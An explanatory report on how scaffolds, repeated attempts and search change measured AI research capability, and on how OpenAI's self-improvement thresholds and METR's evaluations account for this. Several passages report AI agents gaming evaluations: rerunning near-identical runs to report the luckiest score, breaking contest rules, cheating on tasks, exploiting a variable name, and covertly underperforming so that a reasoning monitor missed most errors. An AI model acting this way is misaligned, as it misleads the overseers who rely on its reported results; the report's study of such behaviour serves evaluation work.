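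Automatic scaffold writing also works for coding agents. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that automatic scaffold edits raised an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model. *Meta-Harness*, a blog post about a similar system, describes Claude Code writing scaffolds that beat the best handmade ones in three areas.

In Self-Harness, a model studies its failures and proposes changes to its own scaffold. The weights stay fixed, so an ablation would attribute the whole gain to the scaffold. But no person designed the changes, and anyone with the model could let it repeat the process, so the gain is also a fair measure of what the model can do. The commentary *self harness harnesses that improve themselves* points out that scores on the supposedly held-out tasks helped decide which changes to keep, so those scores are not a final test.

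*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops the weights, the scaffold and the solutions together, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers would need to save each version, then test the old and new weights in both the old and new scaffolds, starting every run without earlier solutions. They would also need to record which version of the model wrote the new scaffold, because the earlier version might not have been able to write it.

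## Comparisons with human engineers and researchers

A comparison between agents and people depends on how many attempts each gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person scores 0.6 in every eight-hour session on a task, while an agent scores 0.9 in one half-hour run out of ten and 0.2 in the other nine. In single runs the agent averages 0.27, well below the person. If the agent uses the same model and scaffold for 16 independent runs over eight hours and keeps the best result, it averages 0.77, above the person.

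The medal cut-offs in MLE-bench can't show how agents compare with people given the same amount of time, because Kaggle's leaderboards don't record how long the human teams worked. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared people and agents with equal time budgets.

### How RE-Bench divides the time

RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research. They include making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does, writing a fast GPU program, and using small training runs to predict good settings for a large one. Human experts, 61 in total, made 71 attempts at the tasks, each lasting eight hours.

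The tasks use different measures, so Wijk and colleagues put them on a common scale:

normalized score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

Each task comes with a working but weak starting solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution by the task's designer scores 1. If the starting script took 300 seconds and the reference took 100, a script that took 150 seconds would score 0.75. A solution that beats the reference scores above 1. Of the expert attempts, 82% scored above 0 and 24% matched or beat the reference.

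A total time budget can go to one long run or several short ones, and only the best run counts. The best run length was 30 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Modular (METR's simple loop) and two hours for o1-preview in AIDE. AIDE's search tree may be why it made better use of longer runs. People worked in eight-hour sessions, so for them a 32-hour budget means the best of four sessions, each by a different expert.

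| Total time per task | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | One session, scored after two hours | Best of 4 | One run | Best agent scores 4 times as high |
| 8 hours | One session | Best of 16 | Best of 4 | People narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | Best of 4 sessions | Best of 64 | Best of 16 | People score twice as high |

The agents start quickly, but people gain more from extra time. On most of the tasks, both can check their true score as they work, so keeping the best run is more realistic here than on Kaggle tasks.

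The 2024 agents look much weaker when each run is scored on its own. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists single-run pass rates on the same seven tasks, taken from METR's public logs. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the pass mark in 9% of its runs and o1-preview in 1%. METR made these runs for its time-horizon measurements, so the scaffolds and time limits may differ from those in the original paper. Still, the rates suggest that the close result at eight hours depended heavily on giving the agents 4 or 16 attempts and each person only one.

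### Whether an agent's hour equals a person's

Agents can finish sooner than a human expert even when both use the same total hours. With enough GPUs, 16 half-hour agent runs can all finish within 30 minutes, while an expert needs a full working day to put in the same eight hours. In RE-Bench, agents also tested solutions more than ten times as often as people did.

An expert in the seventh hour of a task knows what failed in the first six, but an agent starting a new run doesn't know what failed in earlier runs. The 32-hour comparison removes much of this human advantage because it combines four experts who each started afresh. One expert with four days would probably do better than the best of four experts with one day each, at least on tasks where early experiments inform later ones.

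Taking the best of several attempts also means something different for people than for agents. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. The spread comes from luck when the draws are runs of one agent, but it also comes from differences in skill when they are sessions by four experts, so the best session partly reflects selecting the most skilled expert.

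In RE-Bench, an eight-hour agent run cost about $123 in model calls on average, and 32 hours of agent time cost about $490, while an expert's session cost about $1,855. The price of one session would therefore cover about 15 agent runs, or 120 hours of agent time. Since the agents trailed only narrowly at eight hours, they could well have beaten a single expert session at equal spending. These costs leave out GPUs, however, and 120 hours of agent time would use up to 15 times as much GPU time as one session.

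When experiments are expensive, the compute they use may be the best unit for comparing models with human experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 experts on eight AI research tasks. The model under test chose and interpreted the experiments, and a fixed coding agent carried them out, so differences between models can't come from how well they write code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. The human baseline was the best of at least two expert attempts at each task, which is harder to beat than an average expert.

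The apparent rate of progress also depends on the metric. Frontier models' compute efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

How much an engineer can do in an hour is also changing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, much like one of the RE-Bench tasks, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Human results from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what an engineer with current tools can do in a day.

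### Newer models on RE-Bench

In the Stanford AIMS Lab's data, the pass rate for a single run rises from 1% for o1-preview to 19% for o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Extra attempts can't explain this rise because every figure is a rate per run. Scaffolds could explain part of it, since METR has used several over the years. But METR found no clear difference when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds, so most of the improvement probably comes from the models.

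Small gaps between models are weaker evidence because each model had only a few dozen runs. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25% of its runs, a smaller share than the older GPT-5, but this difference could be noise.

The rate for Opus 4.6 corresponds to 38 passes in 39 runs, so this pass mark can hardly distinguish it from anything stronger. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

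### Tests that need new ideas

An agent can do well on RE-Bench by applying known techniques skillfully. Four projects from 2026 test work that is closer to original research:

- In *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to invent a machine learning method that beats published ones.
- In InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, the agent has to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that it has never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarize the results.
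- For *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), researchers deleted the main contribution from published research code. The agent has to replace it with something better.
- Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and had the paper's authors grade the answers.

Whether these results help with attribution depends on what the researchers varied.

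| | Human standard | Attempts or budget | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS-Bench | Best published method the researchers could reproduce | Varied | Varied in one experiment |
| InnovationEval | One recent training technique | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | No comparison |
| FrontierCS 2 | The original authors' code | One five-hour run per task | Tied to the model |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Acceptance at a leading conference | One main run per question | Changed once, along with the model |

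Only MLS-Bench held a model fixed while changing the amount and type of search, so it has the most direct evidence.

### Searching longer for a new method

MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each, the agent may change only one component, such as the optimizer, and cannot improve its score by training for longer or using a bigger model. The agent sees the code of at least three strong published methods. Lyu and colleagues then test its method in at least three settings, for example on different datasets. On each measure, the worst published method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average 42.6 overall rather than 50 because the best method often differs from one measure to another.

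In the main experiment, each agent could take 20 actions and test its work three times.

| | First test | Final submission | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | +7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | +8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | +8.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | +6.7 |

Two further tests closed about half of Opus 4.6's gap to the best human methods. The gains were similar for all five models, so there is little sign that the benefit of this small amount of search depends on the model. The main experiment has no comparison with three independent proposals, so part of each gain may come simply from having three results to choose from.

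Lyu and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro much more search on a few quick tasks. The model made many independent first proposals in one condition, experimented for more rounds in another, and worked inside OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search program, in a third. Independent proposals and longer experimentation often raised the best score on simpler tasks, but the gains soon leveled off. On a harder deep learning task, the extra search never matched the best human method.

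The evolutionary search was given scores for two of the three settings. Its scores in those two held steady or rose, while its score in the hidden setting fell. Toledo and colleagues found a similar pattern in long runs on Kaggle tasks. A search given scores for more settings might have found methods that worked more widely, so the drop reflects a limit of the feedback as well as of the model.

Giving agents more control over their experiments didn't help most of them either. On five language-model training tasks, Lyu and colleagues replaced two of the three full-size tests with a compute budget that the agent could divide among up to 20 tests of different sizes. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget. Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse. The other agents also failed to turn small experiments into better full-size methods.

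The evidence that agents are better at tuning than inventing is less general. When the prompt asked for tuning instead of a new method, the three weaker models improved, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did about equally well with either prompt. Experts who read the submissions found that most recombined the published methods on display and new mechanisms were rare. Careful recombination can still score well. Opus 4.6, which mostly favored careful tuning, beat the best human methods on average in robotics and optimization.

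All five models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the remaining gap. The results on extra search come from one model and a few tasks, but they do not support the idea that enough sampling will produce a better method.

### The same budget with different models

For InnovationEval, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, more than a full run of MLE-bench takes. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access and had to improve on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong method for the later stages of training a language model. In SDPO, the model learns from its own past mistakes.

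GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. This figure corrects for Sol's method slowing training considerably; without the correction, it is 35%. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both agents also used their budgets to make their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the luckiest. This is best-of-k selection among runs with no real differences. According to Owen and Bye, the records show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A larger budget would have allowed more of this, so a score that rose with more search wouldn't prove that an agent was getting closer to a new method.

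Coming up with the idea was difficult, and so was making it work. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither fully matched its results. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Sampling more ideas would not have fixed that. But the experiment didn't compare budgets or scaffolds, so a scaffold with better control over experiments might have helped.

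When solutions can be scored quickly, a stronger model can find improvements that others miss with the same token budget. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable each had 100 million tokens. Only Fable beat the record of 1.98 seconds, reaching 1.828 seconds by adding a step that shrinks the images. It also broke the intended rules in places, and people had to regrade its solution.

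FrontierCS 2 covers more fields, with 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science. The agent has five hours, during which it can submit code changes and get scores on development tests. It then chooses one version for hidden tests. Mang and colleagues derived thresholds, for instance on speed and accuracy, from the original code's results, and the chosen version must meet all of them to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 58% of the tasks, and the other 11 agents each passed fewer than half.

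At least one of the twelve agents passed each of 32 tasks, only four more than Opus 5.5 passed alone, and none passed the other 16. This suggests that adding attempts by weaker agents would help little, though repeated runs of Opus 5.5 might still solve more. Each model ran in only one scaffold, often its developer's own, so the pass rates can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

Mang and colleagues also estimated how the ranking would change under different spending limits, counting any run still going at the limit as a failure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Opus 5.5 at the largest. The method probably underestimates what expensive agents can do on small budgets, because an agent that knew it had only a few dollars might have submitted something earlier.

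One case study suggests that new ideas don't always need more search. The task was to improve a system that lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the original system, every reply includes an extra value for each part of the database, although the user needs only one of them. In its single run, Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced these values with two checksums, an idea from disk arrays that can survive two failed disks. This made replies far smaller than those in any other passing run.

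This result did not stand out by pass rate or final score, and the researchers found the idea only by reading the code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller saving, so a selector that went by score would have preferred Sol's version. More of the usual score-based search could therefore produce a new idea and then discard it.

Some of the success on FrontierCS 2 could also come from memory. The agents couldn't download the original code, but several of the source papers are years old, and their code may have been in the models' training data.

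### Research without an automatic score

Kirgis and colleagues removed the automatic score. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 that were not yet public, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting changes in the data that a prediction model receives. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional GPU credits.

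The original authors rated the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering went well, and the authors found the agents' first ideas similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction, although it had 110 hours left. Both spent less than half of their model-call budget, so a larger budget alone would not have helped.

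To check whether the scaffold was at fault, the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using an outer loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and showed most of the same weaknesses, so unspent money can't fully explain them. It did find a real dataset to work with, while the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the experiment doesn't show which one led to this improvement.

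The evidence on internal reasoning is similarly mixed. Two earlier runs with extended reasoning turned off produced worse papers, but the researchers also revised the scaffold before the main runs.

Independent restarts might help more than longer runs, because each agent became stuck on one idea early. Kirgis and colleagues did not test this, and restarts would require a way to pick the best paper. The scaffold's AI reviewer rejected every draft, but both final papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one. Eight attempts at one question would cost up to $24,000 in model calls, and the original authors might then need days to grade each paper.

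## What developers' AI research thresholds and test reports measure now

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it is good enough at AI research to need stronger safeguards, comparing the results with a threshold written in advance. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and publishes its test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework serve a similar purpose, but each company writes its own thresholds and picks its own tests.

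### What OpenAI's thresholds describe

The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. There are two levels.

Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches the High level when its impact equals that of "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as an early sign of this or, as a late sign, several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that pace, an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks.

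All of these definitions cover more than the underlying model. The High level describes an effect on a company's staff, which depends on the tools they use to work with the model. If OpenAI improved its coding scaffold without changing the model's weights, the effect on its researchers could cross the threshold. The early sign of the Critical level describes an agent, including its scaffold, and the late sign describes the pace of a whole research program.

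A company can also speed up its research by buying more chips or hiring more people, so someone would have to work out how much of a fivefold acceleration came from the model. OpenAI acknowledges that this sign is a lagging indicator. At four weeks per generation, the company would have gone through about three generations of models in the first three months.

A medal rate or a score on a coding test can't directly establish any of this. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests as proxies and sets "indicative thresholds" for them, which are scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results along with other evidence and can ask for deeper investigation. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

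OpenAI's framework requires stronger security controls at the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023. The self-improvement category is newer, because OpenAI split it from a broader category called Model Autonomy in April 2025. The company's September 2026 test results still use the High and Critical levels and repeat the 2025 cybersecurity definitions almost word for word. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices relate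 to California's AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and it leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Elicitation and the missing margin

Under OpenAI's standard for elicitation, its evaluations should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If the company plans to release a model's weights, it should also test what capabilities further training can bring out.

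The standard is meant to match what an adversary in the relevant threat model could extract. This makes sense for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where the concern is an outsider with limited resources. But for self-improvement, the most important user is OpenAI itself, which has unreleased tools and enough computing power to run thousands of attempts. Matching that user in a test would require the company's best internal research scaffold and a very large budget.

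OpenAI also accepts that scaffolds keep improving. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, promises to take this uncertainty into account, and says it will monitor new techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". But its rules on measurement don't specify the size of the safety margin, a date for retesting, or how much scaffold improvement would trigger a retest.

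Under OpenAI's framework, a new scaffold can bring a model back under review if the resulting agentic system substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it, or if the scaffold significantly changes how OpenAI deploys the model. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, so a series of small scaffold improvements might never prompt a new review, although together they could add as much capability as a new model.

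A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, because better elicitation would only raise it. A high score can therefore show that a model has reached a threshold, but concluding from a low score that the model is below the threshold also requires an argument that better elicitation would not close the gap. The size of the margin therefore matters most when a developer concludes that a model is safe enough.

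### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI placed its most capable model, Astra, at the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). It had also placed three earlier models below High in self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

The verdict on Astra draws on five tests, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had dropped two older tests because models were scoring close to the maximum on one, and some questions on the other turned out to be unsolvable.

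- **Internal Research Debugging** uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix.
- **KernelGen 1P** asks the agent to write fast, correct low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT** asks it to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible.
- **PostTrainBench Lite** gives it a pretrained model to improve on a particular benchmark. There are 12 combinations of model and benchmark.
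- **MLE-Bench Revised** is a new version of the Kaggle benchmark, with 72 competitions.

The table compares how OpenAI describes these tests with how METR described its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A dash means the written description doesn't give the information.

| Test | Scaffold | Attempts per task | Who selects the final answer | Budget per attempt | Scaffold comparison |
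|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | – | – | – | – | – |
| KernelGen 1P | – | – | – | – | – |
| NanoGPT | – | – | – | One H100; time limit – | – |
| PostTrainBench Lite | – | – | – | One H100, five hours | – |
| MLE-Bench Revised | No search harness; basic scaffold – | –; up to three scored submissions | – | GPUs; amount – | Harness used only to create reference solutions |
| METR's time horizon | METR's default scaffold | – | The agent | 32 million tokens | Two others, on a different set of tasks |

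OpenAI states that it tried several elicitation methods, including scaffolds and prompts, "where relevant", and that longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability. In its written account, it does not say which methods it tried on which test or how much each one added.

These gaps make the scores hard to interpret. Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI places this below its indicative threshold for High, but the text doesn't give the threshold. With 41 tasks, each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, and if the bugs are a random sample of such problems, the standard error is about 6.5 points. The result would be well below a threshold of 95%, but so close to a threshold of 80% that a few more attempts could reverse it. An appendix lists the same result as below the Critical threshold instead of the High one, which is probably a mistake.

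The scoring rules for the next two tests also limit what they can reveal. NanoGPT's score is the share of training time that the agent eliminates:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Doubling that speed would raise the score by only 14 points, so large speedups add few points near the top of the scale. OpenAI reports that Astra beats its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that success with a small model doesn't show that Astra can run training at the frontier.

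In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent's model scores 0 if it does no better than the original pretrained model and 1 if it matches or exceeds a version that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The Lite version also cuts the time limit from ten hours to five. This saves money, but it underestimates an agent that would have needed eight hours, so the test could miss the danger it is meant to rule out.

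### A search harness inside the scoring

MLE-Bench Revised comes closest to measuring how much search adds. OpenAI first built a reference set of solutions for each competition using a "test-time compute harness", a scaffold that spends extra computation on finding good solutions. It then tests models without the harness and reports how their solutions rank within the set. In a hypothetical set of 100 solutions, a model that beats 40 of them is at the 40th percentile.

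This method is useful for comparing models because the reference set stays fixed. If a new model rises from the 40th to the 70th percentile under the same conditions, the harness can't have caused the improvement. The rise would indicate that the model by itself can now do more of the work that once required an outer search.

It is not a scaffold ablation, though, which would run Astra inside the harness and report both results. Astra's result inside the harness is the more important one for safety, because an organization trying to automate research would use the harness. OpenAI already has the harness and the tasks, so it could report that result without designing a new test. OpenAI's written description also doesn't identify the model that produced the reference solutions, and a weaker model would make high percentiles easier to reach.

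The new version also lets the agent make up to three submissions, see how each one did and adjust its solution. In the original MLE-bench, the agent never learned its score on the hidden test. Even an agent that learned nothing from this feedback would gain by keeping its best submission, since the highest of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Comparisons between models can still be fair because every model gets the same help, but scores on the revised benchmark can't be compared directly with the earlier medal rates.

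OpenAI concludes that the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are both below the High threshold after reporting only their debugging and KernelGen results. This is understandable, since neither model improved on its predecessor in debugging and Sol did worse than its predecessor on KernelGen. But OpenAI reports no result for either model on the benchmark where the role of search is easiest to see.

### Fuller reporting in biology and cybersecurity

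Other parts of the same system card show that better reporting is possible. For SRE-Bench, a test of analyzing software without its source code, OpenAI reports pass@1, pass@4 and the total tokens used across the four attempts. Given four attempts at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many tokens. For another cybersecurity test, OpenAI plots success against the number of tokens spent. These results show whether a model needs many attempts or many tokens to succeed.

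OpenAI's most ambitious elicitation was also in cybersecurity. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra worked in Codex at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version without some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted it to the official release. The self-improvement section describes no comparable run. Having 64 subagents work for two days on an open research problem would be a much harder test of the High threshold than a five-hour training task.

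In biology, OpenAI corrects for one known source of underestimation. Astra refuses many questions about dangerous laboratory work, so OpenAI also reports its score with every refusal counted as correct. On one multiple-choice test, this raises the result from 63.33% to 90%, above the 80% threshold. The correction is deliberately too generous in order to give a cautious upper estimate. The self-improvement results include no comparable correction for underestimation from weak scaffolds or short runs.

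A similar correction would be harder to make there, because developers can count refusals but not the solutions a better scaffold would have found. A developer could still estimate the size of the problem by reporting scores at several budgets and in at least two scaffolds, then asking how much more the scores would have to rise for the model to cross the threshold.

### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

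METR attempted an argument of this kind in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release. The model is now old and the report's forecast ran only to April 2026, but the report is still a useful example of how an evaluator can get from a measured score to a claim about danger.

METR asked whether OpenAI's models might soon make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI. It first estimated that the model it tested would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes (its 50% time horizon), with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

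METR then added a margin. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similar models internally 60 days earlier, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured figure. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a figure below 20 hours.

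METR argued that even a 20-hour horizon would not bring a tenfold acceleration. An agent that fails half of its 20-hour tasks would need people to check its code carefully, and in at least some kinds of work, that probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Such work could not go ten times as fast, even if the AI wrote code instantly. METR also noted that agents had so far done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

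Each step can be challenged. The forecast assumes no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and the last step relies on a rough estimate of how long checking takes. But METR states the margin and the assumptions, so a critic can identify which one to dispute. The margin probably covers some improvement in scaffolds, because METR changed its scaffolds over the years it measured the trend. But the margin wasn't designed to show how much a new scaffold could add to this particular model.

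METR ran a separate, preliminary test of that question using Codex and a simple scaffold that automatically shortens the record of a long run. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold. The estimated horizon in Codex was under an hour, so an evaluator who had used only Codex would have reported less than 40% of METR's figure. METR suspects that Codex suits a different style of work from the one METR's tasks involve. The comparison used a somewhat different set of tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain, but a developer's own product is clearly not always the best scaffold for drawing out its model's abilities.

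METR allowed 32 million tokens, but using more than 5 million per attempt helped only modestly. This is decent evidence that longer runs in the same scaffold would not have changed the conclusion. It doesn't rule out a gain from a scaffold that uses the tokens differently, for example by developing several solutions in parallel.

Scoring decisions also had a large effect. METR found 14 runs in which the model had cheated and counted them as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks instead would have raised it to about 3 hours 28 minutes, and making both changes would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the main estimate. METR had good reasons for its choices and published the alternatives, none of which came close to the 20-hour bound.

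### What access is worth

Developers have evidence that outsiders can't get. They can test a model months before release, use versions without refusals, and set tasks from private research that the model is unlikely to have seen. They can also read complete records of each run. OpenAI used such records to discover a flaw in one of its biology tests that a score alone would not have exposed. The model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and some early versions of Astra had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that only one answer was correct.

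However, reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable safeguard. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide the fact, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. Because Astra was following instructions, these experiments are not evidence that it held back on the research tests, but they weaken the argument that developers would notice if a model did.

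The developer also chooses the tests, the scaffolds and the indicative thresholds, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Astra's High rating in biology already requires the security controls that a High rating in self-improvement would trigger, so on paper OpenAI had little to gain by keeping Astra just below the High threshold in self-improvement. The incentive to keep a model below the threshold is much stronger at the Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt to development.

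A forum essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that independent bodies should make these decisions. It notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 report with no outside evaluator. OpenAI's account of Astra's self-improvement tests mentions no outside evaluator either, although the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biology abilities and the AI security lab Irregular tested its cybersecurity abilities. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman" research scientist precisely enough to distinguish one from today's models, which already exceed people at some narrow research tasks. An outside evaluator would have to rewrite the threshold to fix that problem.

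METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows the limits of independent testing under current arrangements. METR received versions of the model with visible reasoning and found no signs of deliberate underperformance in the 81 records it reviewed. It also relied on written assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify. One, which bears directly on scaffolds, was that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. If that assurance were wrong, METR's margin could be too small without anyone outside OpenAI knowing.

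The evaluation also lasted only two weeks. On November 12, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing. METR collected new results and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

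## What a danger threshold should measure when search keeps improving

A model that passes a safety test today could cross the danger threshold next year without any further training. Someone might write a better scaffold for it, or run it 100 times on each task instead of once. A rule that requires new tests only when a developer trains a new model would miss both changes.

### How much a finished model can gain

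The first systematic estimate of such gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques that people apply after a model's initial training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning (a short round of extra training). The original papers used different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results to a common unit:

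compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute that went into training the model. C′ is the compute a developer would need to train a model that does equally well without the technique. A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance as much as using five times the training compute would.

LATS, for example, is a scaffold that searches a tree of possible actions. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved performance on that benchmark by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would. LATS also uses about 80 times as much computation per problem, because it tries five options at each of up to eight steps and calls the model twice for each option.

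| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS | Above 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning the model to use a web browser | Above 13 in answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained verifier | Above 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
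| Taking 1,000 times as many samples | Above 100 in programming | None | 1,000 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The survey cites an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more organizations could afford to improve a frontier model than the very few that can train one.

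Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single estimate. The benchmarks in the original papers may have been chosen because the techniques did well on them. A gain can also be large only because extra training compute does little for a particular benchmark. One calculation for mathematics gave a gain of 1.2 million, which nobody should take literally. The unit doesn't work for a scaffold that lets a model do something it otherwise couldn't, which may be the most important case for safety.

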